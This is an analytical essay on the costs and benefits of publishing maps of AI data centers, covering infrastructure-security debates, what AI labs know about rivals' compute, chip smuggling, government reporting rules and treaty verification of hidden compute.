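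On January 29 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed a law that requires operators of large infrastructure to assess their risks and protect their sites. The law left the transparency rules unchanged, and a separate resolution dealt with public data, as Lieber explains in *Wie ein neues Gesetz kritische Infrastruktur schützen soll*. In that resolution, parliament asked states and municipalities to review their rules, according to Reuters' *Sicherheit vor Transparenz* (2026). taz's *Das neue Kritis-Dachgesetz* instead presents limits on public data as part of the law.

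The interior ministry followed in November with a draft law that would cut publication duties. Markus Reuter (2026) reports in *Innenminister will Informationsfreiheit durch die Hintertür einschränken* that the ministry was using an infrastructure bill to weaken the general right to government information. In *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“*, he writes that a journalists' union called the plans an attack on press freedom and that the federal data protection commissioner found them legally questionable.

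Manuel Atug, who speaks for an independent group of infrastructure experts, told taz that hiding infrastructure wouldn't deter saboteurs, because anyone can see power lines and hospitals on a map or during a walk. Hiding cable routes could also cause accidents, because builders might dig into cables they didn't know about, and constant requests to the authorities would slow down repairs. Atug (2026) agrees in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Anpassung von Transparenz-, Veröffentlichungs- und Informationspflichten* that infrastructure needs better protection but rejects the assumption that less transparency brings more security.

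None of these sources links either attack to a published map. The government said only that nobody had reported the target of the January attack to it as a weak point. It also said police had counted 121 politically motivated crimes against energy facilities in 2022, 173 in 2023, 151 in 2024 and a provisional 146 in 2025. Those numbers can't settle the argument about transparency, because they all date from before any change in the publication rules. The attacks on substations across the country in September 2026 also came too early to show what effect the draft law would have.

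At a Berlin committee meeting on January 12, recorded in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Inhaltsprotokoll InnSichO 19/64* (2026), a speaker said the state could hardly stop private people from collecting and publishing the positions of visible sites, and could only look more critically at what it published itself. The American law of 1999 has the same gap, because its ban on rankings applies to officials. A similar rule for AI data centers would not cover a private group such as Epoch AI.

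### A map released only as a picture

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory published a similar map without releasing the data behind it. Billy Roberts, a cartographer there, mapped the country's data centers, fiber-optic lines and power transmission lines. Each data center is a dot, sized by its power demand and colored by whether it is operating, under construction or proposed.

The laboratory offers the map only as a static image because the exact routes of the fiber lines and some of the other data are proprietary, sensitive or both, according to Hackaday, a technology site. Readers can see where data centers cluster and how their power demand compares with the nearby grid, but they can't download the coordinates, sort the sites or easily combine them with other records.

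Publishing the map only as a picture is a more useful compromise than removing the ranking from Epoch AI's website while leaving the table available for download. Someone could still measure the dots, but would get only rough positions and sizes. However, outsiders can't properly check the map. Some Hackaday readers complained that it left out important networks and some of the largest campuses, and with only the picture they can't prove it or send in a corrected entry.

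The same readers disagreed about whether collecting such facts in one place was dangerous. No account of the map reports an attack that used it.

### How well these cases fit AI data centers

A chemical plant's worst-case scenario is easier to keep secret than the existence of a large AI campus. Satellite images don't show how far a toxic cloud would travel or which substation a region depends on most, and estimating either takes inside data or a fair amount of modeling. Epoch AI got most of what it needed about the big campuses from pictures, permits and company statements, so withholding an official record of them would hide much less. The data center details most like the chemical scenarios are those that outsiders mostly guess at, such as tenants and chip types.

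There are also far fewer AI data centers. The Justice Department was worried about someone sorting through 15,000 chemical plants, whereas Epoch AI tracks 99 sites. The ranking is still valuable, because although anyone could read about 99 sites in a weekend, they would first have to know which 99. Patrick Quirk's map has 18,110 data centers of all kinds, and Epoch's hub picks out about one for every 180 of those. This helps attackers as well as legislators, and it resembles what worried the department in 2000.

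A release at a chemical plant can kill people who live nearby, so they have an urgent reason to read the plant's plan, and a terrorist has a reason to choose the plant as a target. An attack on an AI data center would mostly hurt the owner and its customers, although the strikes in the Gulf also interrupted banking and payments for ordinary people. The balance the two agencies struck in 2000 therefore doesn't apply to data centers, but their procedure might. They estimated the risks and the benefits separately and published both estimates before proposing a rule. Epoch announced its hub without discussing the security of the sites.

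AI data centers also change faster than chemical plants or substations. Epoch estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months. At that rate it would more than triple in a year, so if Epoch published its figures a year late, the largest site on the public map might have less than a third of the capacity of the actual largest site. The delay would mislead legislators as well as attackers looking for the most important site.

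The lack of a traced attack is weak evidence that publication was safe. Suppose that a published map led to attacks at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years would be:

P(no attacks) = e^(−λT)

The EPA's tool was online for about 13 months, and Epoch's hub has been online for about as long. If such a map caused one attack a year on average, the chance of no attacks in 13 months would still be roughly one in three. To rule out a rate of one attack per decade with 95% confidence, we would need about 30 years without an attack.

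Even that assumes investigators would always find out when an attacker had used the map, and they often can't because people can read a website anonymously. This anonymity was one of the Justice Department's main objections to posting the chemical data.

The longer record of chemical plants is also weak evidence on whether secrecy prevents attacks. Terrorists have not struck a North American plant since the 1970s, according to the database the EPA cites, but officials have kept the plants' worst-case scenarios off the internet. Supporters of secrecy can credit the restriction, but there were no such attacks in the 1980s either, before anyone had thought of restricting the data. Because the government has never posted the scenarios, we can't know whether posting them would have led to attacks.

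Harm from withholding this information is just as hard to trace. If a company doesn't fix a valve because its neighbors aren't watching, that reason won't appear in any accident report.

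## How much AI companies and data center builders already know

mesaoptimizer guessed that data center builders and frontier labs already have a good picture of the world's compute. If so, a public map tells them little. Nobody seems to have surveyed these companies, so we have to judge the guess by indirect evidence, such as what they see in their own business, what they can buy and what they have said about their rivals.

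No company sees most of the world's compute directly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of it at the end of 2025. Each presumably knows its own chips very well, but Google, the largest owner, held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, so even Google had to estimate the rest.

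### What chipmakers know

Nvidia is probably the best-informed company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about two thirds of the world's AI compute. Many of these chips went first to companies that assemble servers, but Nvidia evidently knows who most of the final buyers are. It often tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half. Epoch AI reasons that this share must include chips bought through intermediaries, because direct purchases alone could hardly make up that much of the revenue.

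Nvidia also knows something about who rents its chips. In its annual report for the year ending January 2026, it said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch thinks this was very likely OpenAI.

Outsiders have to reconstruct what Nvidia can read in its own accounts. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. About 88% of the total came from data center products, so Epoch put Microsoft's share of that part at about 21%. It then checked such shares against what the buyers spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta had stayed at its 2024 share of about 11%, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of its spending in a year when it was building quickly for AI, so Epoch raised Meta's share for 2025 to about 13%. The last step allows for the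 lower prices that hyperscalers pay:

Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers account for half of sales and receive a 5 to 10% discount, they get about 3 to 6% more chips for their money.

These reconstructions are rough. Epoch AI can't say who owns about a quarter of Nvidia's compute, though dozens of smaller cloud companies probably hold much of it. In April 2026, Epoch found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from its "other" category, which had inflated its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

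Nvidia can learn less about buildings from its accounts. A sale to a server assembler doesn't show which hall the chips will go into or whether the hall is ready. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, the commercial dataset that also relies on satellite images, is marketed to chip and equipment companies that want to know where their products will be installed and which sites are running late. A chipmaker could therefore learn something from a map of sites, even though it knows more than anyone else about totals.

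### What hyperscalers learn as landlords

A hyperscaler knows its own sites, power contracts and delivery dates, and learns about its rivals partly by doing business with them. OpenAI rents computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from CoreWeave and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Meta has signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

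Google therefore supplies compute to two companies that compete with its own lab, and SpaceX supplies one. Each supplier knows how many chips a customer rents from it, which is better information than any map could give, but this covers only the compute it supplies. It is also unclear whether a cloud business would share these details with its own company's AI lab, and its contracts may forbid it.

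Companies that rent data center capacity to AI developers may soon know less about how much compute those developers have. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing reveals plans to set up its own data centers. Amazon and Google would be able to learn about the compute in those buildings only from the same permits and pictures that everyone else uses.

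Pilz and colleagues observe that cloud providers often stay vague about the number and size of their largest systems to avoid giving competitors unnecessary information. This suggests that competitors don't already know everything, although staying vague is so easy that a company might do it anyway. Slow Boring also describes an industry team that knew only roughly what its competitors were doing.

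### What the labs say about each other

In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reports that OpenAI put its own capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and expected it to reach 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027.

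OpenAI had reasons to make Anthropic look small in its memo to investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that the memo followed Anthropic's announcement of a more powerful model, and Quartz reports that both companies were moving toward stock market listings.

The estimate for 2025 nevertheless seems about right, or even too high. Epoch compared it with press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% of what OpenAI spent, whereas the memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's share of spending may have been lower because it added much of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less per unit of compute by using a lot of Google's and Amazon's own chips. Epoch also estimated that two Amazon campuses were supplying Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents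 by the end of 2025. With the chips Anthropic rented elsewhere, that fits a total of more than a million, about what 1.4 gigawatts would provide.

This is the best evidence for mesaoptimizer's guess, since it shows that a lab had a plausible figure for its main rival's compute. Epoch bases its estimate of Anthropic's 2025 compute mainly on OpenAI's figure, so in this case the public learned from the lab. But the memo, as reported, doesn't explain how OpenAI got the number. OpenAI may have bought data, relied on industry contacts or used Epoch's hub, which had been online for five months.

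Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much less specific. In December 2025 he complained that some companies were "YOLO-ing" (taking reckless risks), and in February he said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some of them. Chief executives have good reasons to be vague in public, so this doesn't show that Anthropic lacked figures.

Labs can also learn about rivals from financial filings. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Satellite images could not show that split. But the filing does not give Anthropic's compute in gigawatts or break it down by type of chip, and according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, the public version redacts the total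 that Anthropic has committed to spend. Outside estimates of its spending plans range from $518 billion to $807 billion, partly because they count different things.

CoreWeave, which is already listed, discloses more. Epoch used the company's reported chip counts and power capacity to estimate that it owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 811,000 to 866,000. Epoch's range for Anthropic's capacity was far wider, at about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Rivals hardly need a map of data centers to estimate the computing capacity of a listed company that reports figures like CoreWeave's.

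Two well-informed people could give different figures for a lab's compute, depending on whether they count the chips other companies use to sell access to the lab's models through their own services. Epoch counts the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use this way for Anthropic's models, which probably make up around 10% of its figure for Anthropic's compute. It leaves out the chips Microsoft uses this way for OpenAI's models, which could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

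### What money can buy

SemiAnalysis advertises data on more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. It claims to identify the customer for each megawatt and to show how many megawatts OpenAI and Anthropic use for training and for inference in each building. It sells a separate model of chip shipments to more than 60 customers, including the big Chinese cloud companies.

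The sales page for SemiAnalysis's data lists hyperscalers and AI cloud companies as buyers who want "competitive analysis of every other buildout." An earlier description of the product says its clients include hyperscalers and major semiconductor companies. SemiAnalysis doesn't name the clients and has an interest in making the list sound impressive, but a firm that sells this kind of data is unlikely to invent its main group of customers.

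If hyperscalers pay for these data, they didn't already have all of them, but after buying them they are unlikely to learn much more from a free map of 99 sites. mesaoptimizer's guess about the result may therefore be right even if the companies have to buy much of what they know.

SemiAnalysis doesn't post a price for its data, but the largest firms can almost certainly afford it. A $9 million payment would have been about 0.1% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026.

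The paid data may be less reliable than advertised. Pilz and colleagues point out that commercial databases usually don't disclose their methods and sources, so outsiders can't check them the way they can check Epoch's. SemiAnalysis says it tracks facilities with publicly available evidence, such as permits, property records and satellite images. These sources seem unlikely to show how a tenant divides its chips between training and inference, so the figures for that split are probably estimates.

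The free and paid datasets also draw on each other. Epoch learned of one large Texas site from Aterio, another data company, and relies heavily on the research that analysts make public. It warns that its ownership figures are no substitute for paid research.

### What the free datasets miss

Pilz and colleagues measured the gaps in their dataset in early 2025 by comparing the chips it listed with public estimates of how many chips each company owned and how many of each type had been made.

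| Company or type of chip | Publicly reported total, end of 2024 | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 H100s | 14 to 25% |
| Google, Nvidia chips only | 170,000 H100s bought in 2024 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 chips of the H100's generation | 3% |
| Apple | 180,000 H100s | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200, all owners | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 20 to 37% |
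| Google's own chips (TPUs) | More than 4 million | Under 4% |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 1 million | 0% |

The figures for Amazon conflict, giving 10% in one place and 0% in another. Google's chips were nearly absent because Google used them internally and had little reason to publicize more than a few large systems. Nvidia and AMD, by contrast, sell to many customers and benefit from announcing successful projects.

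Epoch AI has since closed much of the gap in the totals by tracking chip sales instead of buildings. It estimated that Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Broadcom, which helps produce these chips, shipped about 2 million more H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. A rival can therefore track Google's and Amazon's chips fairly well without a map of data centers. The count still leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips, though Epoch notes that these companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

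Sales figures don't show where the chips are. Epoch's ownership data leave out location, and the hub covers less than half of the world's compute. To find out which of Google's campuses could train its next model, a competitor would still need a map or a paid dataset.

xAI is the case where the map gives the most. Nearly all the compute it owned at the end of 2025 was in two large data centers in the Memphis area, so Epoch could estimate the company's total, about 550,000 H100-equivalents, from the hub. The same method would miss most of what Google owns, because its chips are spread over many sites.

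Coverage of Chinese sites remains the weakest. The dataset Pilz and colleagues built held between 10 and 20% of the compute that the research firm IDC attributed to China in each year from 2020 to 2024. Chinese announcements often gave no chip type, or reported one total for several data centers. The dataset covered the United States about as well, but coverage of large American sites has since improved a lot, while the hub still has only a handful of Chinese ones.

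### Chips that even the sellers have lost

The US government bans unlicensed exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. On these figures, someone who counted only legal imports and Chinese-made chips would miss between a fifth and more than half of the country's compute.

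Earlier estimates were lower and rougher. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records give another hint, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

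Nvidia can lose track of these chips because most of them seem to pass through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia. In 2026, US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Sellers can inspect their customers' premises, but smugglers have deceived inspectors, according to a press investigation cited in Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee.

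A map of buildings wouldn't reveal smuggled chips either, because analysts usually infer a hall's chips from its owner's known purchases, which don't include smuggled ones. If analysts assumed that a Chinese hall held Huawei chips when it held recent Nvidia ones, they could underestimate its compute by a factor of two or more. The Chinese buyers know what they have, but American labs and builders probably don't, so mesaoptimizer's guess is least convincing for smuggled chips.

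### Whether a free map changes what rivals do

People who worry about an AI race might fear that a map pushes companies to build faster, since a company that sees its rival's campus growing could order more chips to keep up. OpenAI's memo shows that labs use such comparisons to justify spending. OpenAI told investors that it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and planned 30 by 2030, and that the gap with Anthropic mattered because a shortage of compute now limited its products.

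But OpenAI wrote this using its own estimates, and companies had made huge commitments before Epoch's map existed. For example, OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate project in January 2025, ten months before the map launched. Knowing that a rival is ahead also doesn't always lead a lab to match it. Amodei knew that others were spending more and presented Anthropic's restraint as responsible.

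Anthropic has since made enormous commitments of its own, and its filing suggests that it did so to meet demand, since customers have consistently wanted more compute than the company had. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, according to taekim. With that growth, Anthropic would probably have bought far more compute even if it had known nothing about OpenAI's.

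The map is also too imprecise to show reliably, on its own, which of two labs with similar capacity has more. By OpenAI's own figures, OpenAI had about 1.36 times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch's estimate for a single site could be off by a factor that large. Some of the errors would cancel out across several sites, but guesses about which company uses each site would add others.

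A map might affect spending more through people who don't buy commercial data than through those who do. Investors, journalists or politicians could point to the ranking and ask why a company or country is falling behind. This is a plausible guess, as none of the sources documents a case of it.

Builders are unlikely to choose sites with Epoch AI's free map, because it adds a planned data center only after construction has started. By then the developer has usually secured the land and power, so a rival would need to know about the site much earlier to outbid them. SemiAnalysis claims to start following a site when someone assembles the land and files for permits, so its data are better suited to finding sites that early. The free map shows where other companies have secured a lot of power, but not how much is left.

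Public data could also calm exaggerated fears, though figures for total compute are better for this than a map of data centers. Epoch estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each of the top American hyperscalers owned more than that. This might reassure an American politician who believed that China was about to overtake the United States, but estimates of chip smuggling would be less reassuring.

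### Who else gains

Small AI labs probably gain a little from a public map. They rent their compute, so a startup about to sign a long contract could check whether the promised building exists and is close to finished, though not whether it has spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but the rest isn't necessarily for rent, since Google and Meta use a lot of it for advertising and recommendations.

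Among investors, the free map mostly helps those who can't afford commercial data. Epoch doesn't recommend using its separate ownership figures for financial analysis because it assigns chips to companies without applying strict legal or accounting rules.

Governments without large intelligence services may gain the most, because Epoch has done work that they would struggle to do or pay for. Pilz and colleagues say that data on AI supercomputers can help governments judge their countries' position in AI and plan for growing demand on the grid. Even the best-equipped governments may have gaps in what they know. ChinaTalk hoped that the US government secretly had a credible figure for China's compute, but published its own estimate in case the government didn't.

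## Whether regulators need the list to be public

A government can require companies under its authority to report what they have built, and can keep the reports confidential. For those companies, a public map helps the government only if it adds information missing from the reports or lets other people use facts that officials would keep private.

### What a regulator does with a list

Sastry and colleagues identify three uses of compute in governing AI: seeing who can build advanced systems, steering resources toward beneficial ones, and enforcing rules. A list of sites helps mostly with the first. They suggest several ways to find out who can build advanced systems, including estimates from public information, compulsory reports from cloud companies and developers, and an international registry of chips.

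The simplest use of a list is to apply a size threshold. The Biden order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁰ operations per second. In the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI uses, this equals:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100-equivalents

Colossus 2 has about 22 times the threshold amount of computing power, so nobody needs a precise estimate to classify it. Huawei's Wuhu campus is harder to classify. Epoch's current estimate of 53,000 H100-equivalents is 5% above the threshold, but if that estimate is off by a factor of up to 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 38,000 to 74,000. The US order didn't apply to Huawei, but a treaty with the same threshold would run into this problem. The order also didn't say which arithmetic to use. In 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 is half as fast, the threshold would be about 101,000 chips.

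Sites near the threshold are also the most likely to be missing from a public map. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 50,500 H100-equivalents need only about 41 megawatts, and Epoch often doesn't detect sites under 100 megawatts.

A regulator can also compare the list with what companies have declared, to find sites that nobody reported. The list helps officials decide where to inspect first, but they also need the legal right to enter and someone inside who can explain the machines. They can check a company's public claims against dated pictures, as the Federation of American Scientists did with Khazna's construction schedule. Officials can do all of this with a confidential list, provided it is accurate.

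### What the United States asked companies to report

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. Developers of the most capable models also had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

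On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. A company that owned a huge cluster but only rented it out might not have received the survey. A list of sites would have helped the bureau decide whom to ask.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). A company above a threshold would email the bureau every quarter about its activities and its plans for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

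The reporting burden would have been small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to report. Companies that didn't comply risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

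The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The act also bars officials from publishing this information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The table compares this system with Epoch AI's map.

| What a regulator wants to know | Epoch AI's map | The US order and proposed rule |
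|---|---|---|
| Location | Shown for each site it has found | Required for each large cluster |
| Computing power | An outside estimate | The company's own figure |
| Who uses the chips | Sometimes a guess | Labs report their own training runs |
| Security | Left out | Protection of training and model weights |
| Future plans | Construction timelines, sometimes years ahead | The next six months |
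| Foreign companies | Some, with few in China | Mostly outside the rule |
| Who can check the answers | Anyone | Officials |

Companies' reports would have been better on most of the points where the map is weak. The order also told the department to draft a rule that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, which satellite pictures can't show. The map does better on foreign companies. It also does better on future data centers, because a large campus takes much longer than six months to build.

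A confidential register also has security problems. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A single government file with the location, power and defenses of every large American cluster would be far more useful to a spy than Epoch's map, which leaves out the defenses. Another part of the order required agencies to review their data before release because federal data that is harmless item by item can be risky in combination. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through compute.

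The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about three months after the deadline for comments. The public never saw the survey's answers, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were. Ten months after the revocation, Epoch launched its hub, which doesn't depend on a presidential order. A later president might revive the reports with a new order if the powers in the 1950 act are still in force, but the companies would have to start reporting again and the government's records would have a gap.

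### Registers in Europe and elsewhere

The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report every year, for an EU register, on matters such as their electricity and water use. The requirement comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a European Commission regulation of 2024. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the whole Union but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The directive separately requires operators to publish some facts themselves, with an exception for business secrets.

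The EU register covers far smaller sites than the US order did. At a rough ratio of 10,000 H100s to 10 megawatts, a site at its 500-kilowatt threshold could run about 500 H100s, a hundredth of the American threshold. But it is an energy register and wasn't designed to show who is training a model or on which chips. The published totals can help someone plan a country's grid, but they don't show whether any one site could train a leading model, and residents can't use them to look up a nearby data center.

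Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins report in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that Norway requires data center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. They expect more governments to adopt such requirements, and think the secrecy around compute no longer suits the public interest now that governments want to use compute to regulate AI. Information on workloads is closer to what an AI regulator needs than a list of locations and sizes.

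Some U.S. states have begun to regulate AI developers directly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but not to report where their chips are.

### What outsiders add

The proposed American rule contains a little evidence that regulators use public data even when they can compel answers. The bureau cited Epoch AI's public database of large models to support its claim that nearly every model in use fell below the reporting threshold for models. It had already received companies' answers to its own survey but couldn't publish them, and the database let it give a reason that readers could check.

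The bureau's estimate of zero to 15 companies shows how little the public may learn from a confidential system. Anyone in Congress who read it couldn't have told whether the rule would affect a whole industry or nobody. Epoch's first 13 sites averaged about 190,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times the threshold for clusters. The size of sites doesn't show how many companies the rule would cover, but a legislator could have got a better sense of the scale from the map.

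Legislators have practical reasons to want a public list. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that bills for statewide bans on new data centers are advancing in some American states and that some counties already have temporary bans. A legislator voting on a ban needs to know which campuses are already under construction. A confidential federal register wouldn't help unless the law allowed officials to share it.

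Outsiders can also catch what officials miss or ignore. For example, the aerial photographs that revealed too many gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, and led to public complaints, came from a flight for SELC, an environmental law group. A resident can show such a picture to a reporter or a judge. Nobody outside the government could have done this with a confidential report, or known if officials had failed to act on it.

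This is good evidence for the value of public scrutiny, though the flight targeted a site people already knew about. The permit was as important as the picture, because without it nobody could have known how many turbines were allowed.

A regulator can also use an independent list to estimate how much it is missing. Suppose that its confidential register has A sites, a public map has B, and C sites are on both. Then:

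Estimated total ≈ A × B ÷ C

In an invented example, companies have declared 120 sites above some threshold, a map shows 99 of that size, and 80 appear on both lists. The estimated total is about 149. The two lists together include 139 sites, so about ten are probably missing from both. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. Famous sites tend to be on both, so the number of missing sites is probably higher.

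The method fails if the mapmakers copy the regulator's register, so a government would not get this benefit by publishing its own register. The regulator needs someone to look for sites independently. It could hire its own analysts and keep their findings secret, but then outsiders would have to trust that it had compared those findings with the register and acted on the results.

Epoch AI's map covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, so a regulator who finds no suspicious site on it has learned little about the rest. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. If 54% of even that older total were missing from the map, the gap would be 10.8 million, enough for more than 200 clusters at the American threshold. Much of the missing compute is probably in older or smaller sites that no regulator would worry about, but the map alone can't confirm that.

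Governments with neither satellites nor authority over the companies would probably benefit most from publication. Cloud companies give outsiders very little information. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, and none would or could say how many GPUs the companies kept in each region.

### Checking a treaty

A regulator can punish a domestic company that lies. But two states that limit AI development by treaty have to check each other, and neither can search the other's buildings without permission.

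In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for monitoring AI chips under a treaty. They divide the work for states into three parts: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, tracking new chips so that they reach monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. They conclude that as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous AI system falls, hidden chips are the first thing a treaty would fail to control.

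The other two parts are easier because inspectors start from a known site or a known manufacturer. At a declared site, they could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, rerun some of the computations and, as a last resort, cut the power. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to follow. Hidden chips have already left the factory, and inspectors would have to search for them.

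Satellites are useful for this because a state can use them without the other side's permission. Aircraft need access to its airspace, and measuring electricity use needs the help of its power companies. Koopmanschap and Barten put the satellite detection limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that nobody is hiding the site. Cooling equipment reveals a data center of that size because the building may cover only about 2,000 square meters, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

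Finding a data center doesn't show that it is used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which probably misses some. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. The mines draw power steadily, as AI data centers do, so analysts who look only at electricity use could confuse the two.

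Most proposals that limit computing speed set the limit far below what satellites can find. One would monitor any group of 16 or more H100s. Two others would start regulating at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 50 and 500 H100s respectively. A map made from overhead images would be nearly useless for enforcing those limits. It could help more with the outright bans in the same two proposals, which start at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s, although 5,000 is still below the size that satellites reliably find.

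Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They use chip sales to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million as the limit. If each of those chips matched an H100, they would be enough for about 20 clusters at the American threshold.

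That limit is loose, and "around a million" is a judgment about how many more chips someone could trace. But the limit comes from counting chips, which suggests that treaty inspectors would learn more from chip makers' sales records than from a better map. Intelligence agencies may also find smaller sites than open research can, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge.

A public map would be most useful on the day a treaty starts. If the parties track every new chip after that, they have to search for hidden chips only once. Each party would declare its sites, and the others could check the declaration against public information. A state that left out a campus on Epoch's map would have to explain why. A map made years earlier would be especially useful because its makers would have had no stake in the treaty.

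Public evidence is also easier to use in a dispute. A state whose spy satellites catch another state cheating may not want to reveal what those satellites can see. It can instead show everyone a commercial image, which small states can buy and check for themselves. The Federation of American Scientists sees satellite images as one layer of verification among several. Its checklist of construction stages, from clearing the land to commissioning, could give inspectors from different countries common terms for describing an unfinished site.

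The parties don't strictly need a public list, because they could exchange lists in confidence and let an international agency hold them. The agency would have better information than any map, but countries outside the agreement, and citizens of the countries in it, would have to take its word. Koopmanschap and Barten didn't study how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. A shared public list might help with that if either country doubted the agency, but this is untested for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open what should happen after someone finds a violation.

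### Whose law applies to a site

A map shows where a data center is, but more than one government may claim authority over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main grounds for such claims. A state can regulate what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and its citizens and companies wherever they are (the nationality principle). An Amazon data center in Bahrain is therefore subject to Bahraini law because of its location and to American law because of its operator.

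The proposed American rule relied on both principles. It covered companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, as well as people in the United States. An American company with a large cluster in the Gulf would have had to report it to the US government, regardless of what the host government knew.

Through the third quarter of 2024, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used reported investment as a rough measure of compute.

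| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
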